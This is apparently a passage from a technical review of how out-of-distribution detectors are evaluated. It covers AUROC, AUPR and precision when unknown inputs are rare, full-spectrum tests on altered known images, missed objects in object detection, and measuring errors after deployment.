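On TinyImageNet, SNGP scores better than ODIN on AUTC but accepts more than three times as many unknown images. Ranking by AUROC puts the better detector first in all three tests.

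A more useful recommendation in the same paper is to apply one threshold to every set of unknown images. FPR95 does this automatically when known images are positive, because its threshold depends only on them. When unknown images are positive, the threshold changes with each set of them, so the results don't describe any single system. A tester who worries about sensitivity to the threshold can also set it on several samples of known images and report how much the error rates vary. Rescaling the scores changes AUTC but not these error rates.

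### When unknown inputs are rare

Even with a well-chosen threshold, most alarms can be false if unknown inputs are rare. Suppose a detector accepts 95 percent of known inputs and 36 percent of unknown ones, and 1 percent of 10,000 inputs are unknown. It would flag 64 of the 100 unknown inputs and 495 of the 9,900 known ones, so about 89 percent of its alarms would be false.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
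|---|---|---|
| 9,900 known inputs | 9,405 | 495 |
| 100 unknown inputs | 36 | 64 |

The detector raises 559 alarms, and only 64 of them, or 11 percent, are correct. In a test with equal numbers of known and unknown inputs, 93 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

The share of alarms that are right is the precision for unknown inputs. If π is the share of inputs that are unknown, r the share of unknown inputs that the detector rejects, and a the share of known inputs that it rejects, then

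precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)a).

Here the detector rejects 64 percent of unknown inputs (r = 0.64) and 5 percent of known ones (a = 0.05). If only one input in 1,000 is unknown, precision falls to 1.3 percent. If 1 percent of inputs are unknown and the detector rejects 64 percent of them, it can reject at most 0.65 percent of known inputs for half of its rejections to be correct.

A stricter limit on false alarms raises precision but causes the detector to miss more unknown inputs. If the scores follow the equal-spread Gaussian model, a threshold that accepts 99 percent of known inputs produces 136 alarms, of which 37 are correct. Precision rises to 27 percent, and the detector misses 63 of the 100 unknown inputs, up from 36.

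A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the first example, the detector lowers the share of unknown inputs among those accepted from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. If a person can check an alarm in a few seconds, 559 checks may be worthwhile to find 64 foreign objects. The same alarm rate would be intolerable if each alarm stopped a production line.

### The area under the precision–recall curve

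A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Unlike AUROC, the area under this curve (AUPR) depends on how common unknown inputs are in the test set. A detector with random scores has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives.

The nine-image example shows the effect. With unknown images as positives, the detector flags the images with the lowest scores first. Precision is 1/1 when it catches the first unknown image, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The fourth unknown image ties with a known image, so both are flagged together and precision is 4/7. The average of these four values, a standard way to estimate AUPR, is 0.83. If the test contained ten copies of each known image, the last two values would drop to 3/13 and 4/34 and the average to 0.59, while AUROC would stay at 0.825.

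The results of Khosla and Gangadharaiah show a similar pattern with real messages. For MSP on CLINC150, AUPR was 62.2 percent on validation data with 3 percent unknown messages, 82.6 percent with 9 percent unknown and 87.4 percent on a test set with 18 percent unknown. AUROC stayed between 96.2 and 96.5 percent. The messages differed between these sets, but the nearly constant AUROC suggests that the share of unknown messages caused most of the change in AUPR.

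AUPR also depends on which group counts as positive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues describe an imaginary detector with an AUROC of 84.7 percent. Its AUPR is 92.7 percent when known inputs count as positive and 63.9 percent when unknown inputs do.

AUPR is informative if the test set has the same mix of known and unknown inputs as the intended use. Test sets made by splitting classes rarely do, because the numbers of known and unknown classes determine the mix. In the standard TinyImageNet split, 90 percent of test images are unknown, so random scores give an AUPR of about 90 percent when unknown images are the positive class. Readers who know roughly how common unknown inputs will be can instead calculate precision from a detector's error rates, if the paper reports both rates at a few thresholds.

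### Known classes that look different

A class split normally takes its known test images from the same source as the training images. It therefore doesn't show whether the detector will reject a familiar object that looks unusual. Zhang and colleagues test this in the full-spectrum part of OpenOOD v1.5. They keep the unknown images the same but add three kinds of altered or newly collected image to the known group:

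- 10,000 images with blur, noise and other faults, spread over 15 types of damage and five levels of severity (ImageNet-C).
- Paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of 200 known classes (ImageNet-R).
- New photographs of the original 1,000 classes, collected separately (ImageNet-V2).

For a classifier of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, adding these images lowered the AUROC of MSP from 76.0 to 60.8 percent on near unknowns and from 85.2 to 72.3 percent on far ones. Most of the detectors tested lost more than 10 points on near unknowns. MOS, a method that sorts classes into broader groups, lost the least, falling from 72.9 to 66.2 percent.

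MSP does worse on the added images than these averages show. AUROC is an average over known images, so the two results imply a separate AUROC for the added ones. The standard test has 45,000 known images. If there are 50,000 added images, including 30,000 from ImageNet-R, MSP's AUROC on them alone is about 47 percent against near unknowns. MSP would then be slightly less likely to accept an image of a known class in an unfamiliar style or condition than an image of a new class.

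The classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.2 to 54.4 percent, when the added images were included in the known group, which implies an accuracy of about 35 percent on the added images alone. Many of the rejections would therefore prevent wrong labels, so the lower AUROC is less of a problem for users who count such rejections as correct.

Training on more varied images helped somewhat. AugMix, which trains the network on mixtures of randomly altered versions of each image, raised MSP's full-spectrum AUROC on near unknowns from 60.8 to 63.1 percent. SHE, which compares an image's features with stored patterns for each class, improved more, from 61.2 to 69.7 percent.

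### Objects that get no prediction

An image classifier gives every image a score, but an object detector first has to find the objects. It draws boxes around parts of an image, labels them and discards those with low confidence. A separate out-of-distribution detector then scores the remaining boxes. If the object detector draws no box around a camel on the road, the camel never gets an out-of-distribution score.

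*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual benchmark for this task ignores such failures because it computes AUROC and FPR95 only from the boxes that remain. For an object detector trained on driving scenes, the scores left out 59 percent of the images in one set of unknowns because those images had no boxes. Even where boxes exist, they may surround something other than the unknown object.

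Suppose 100 images each show one camel, and the object detector draws a box around 40 of the camels. If the system then rejects 36 of those boxes as unknown, its success rate on the benchmark is 90 percent. Of all 100 camels, the system has recognised 36 as unknown objects, labelled four as something familiar and missed 60.

Montoya and colleagues removed images that contained known objects, such as people and dining tables, and used labelled boxes to count how many unknown objects each system found. On average, systems found about 14 percent of the unknown objects most similar to the known classes. Some families of methods found about 3 percent of the least similar objects, and others found about 9 percent. But systems were also more likely to give similar objects a known label. AUROC and FPR95 showed no clear difference between the similar and dissimilar sets.

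The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, because the training data also differed. The most similar objects were used to test systems trained on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 classes, while the least similar were used to test systems trained on driving scenes. Some objects in the images also lack labels, so a system could get no credit for finding them. The results also depend on the minimum confidence the object detector needs to keep a box. Lowering that minimum would pass more unknown objects to the second step, along with more mistaken boxes.

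### Measuring errors after deployment

Mondal and colleagues write that current benchmarks mask "a serious gap between experimental practice and real-world deployment". Their evidence is that a detector's results, and even the ranking of detectors, change with the images used for tuning. But they ran these experiments on OpenOOD, so they didn't measure errors in a deployed system. Rabinowitz and colleagues also used benchmark images to imitate deployment. Both studies identify ways a benchmark score could mislead, but neither measures how far error rates in deployment differ from those on the benchmark.

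The share of unknown inputs that a detector accepts is difficult to measure in the field because nobody notices them. In the example with 10,000 inputs, checking all 559 alarms would reveal the 64 unknown inputs that the detector caught. To estimate how many it missed, someone would also have to label a random sample of the accepted inputs. A sample of 1,000 would contain about four unknown inputs, but it could easily contain two or six, which would put the estimated share at 23 or 47 percent when the true figure is 36 percent.

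Checking more of the inputs that score just above the threshold can make the estimate more precise, because missed unknowns are usually more common there. The calculation then has to weight each checked input to account for its chance of selection. Some high-scoring inputs still need checking, since an unknown object that closely resembles a known class may score well above the threshold.
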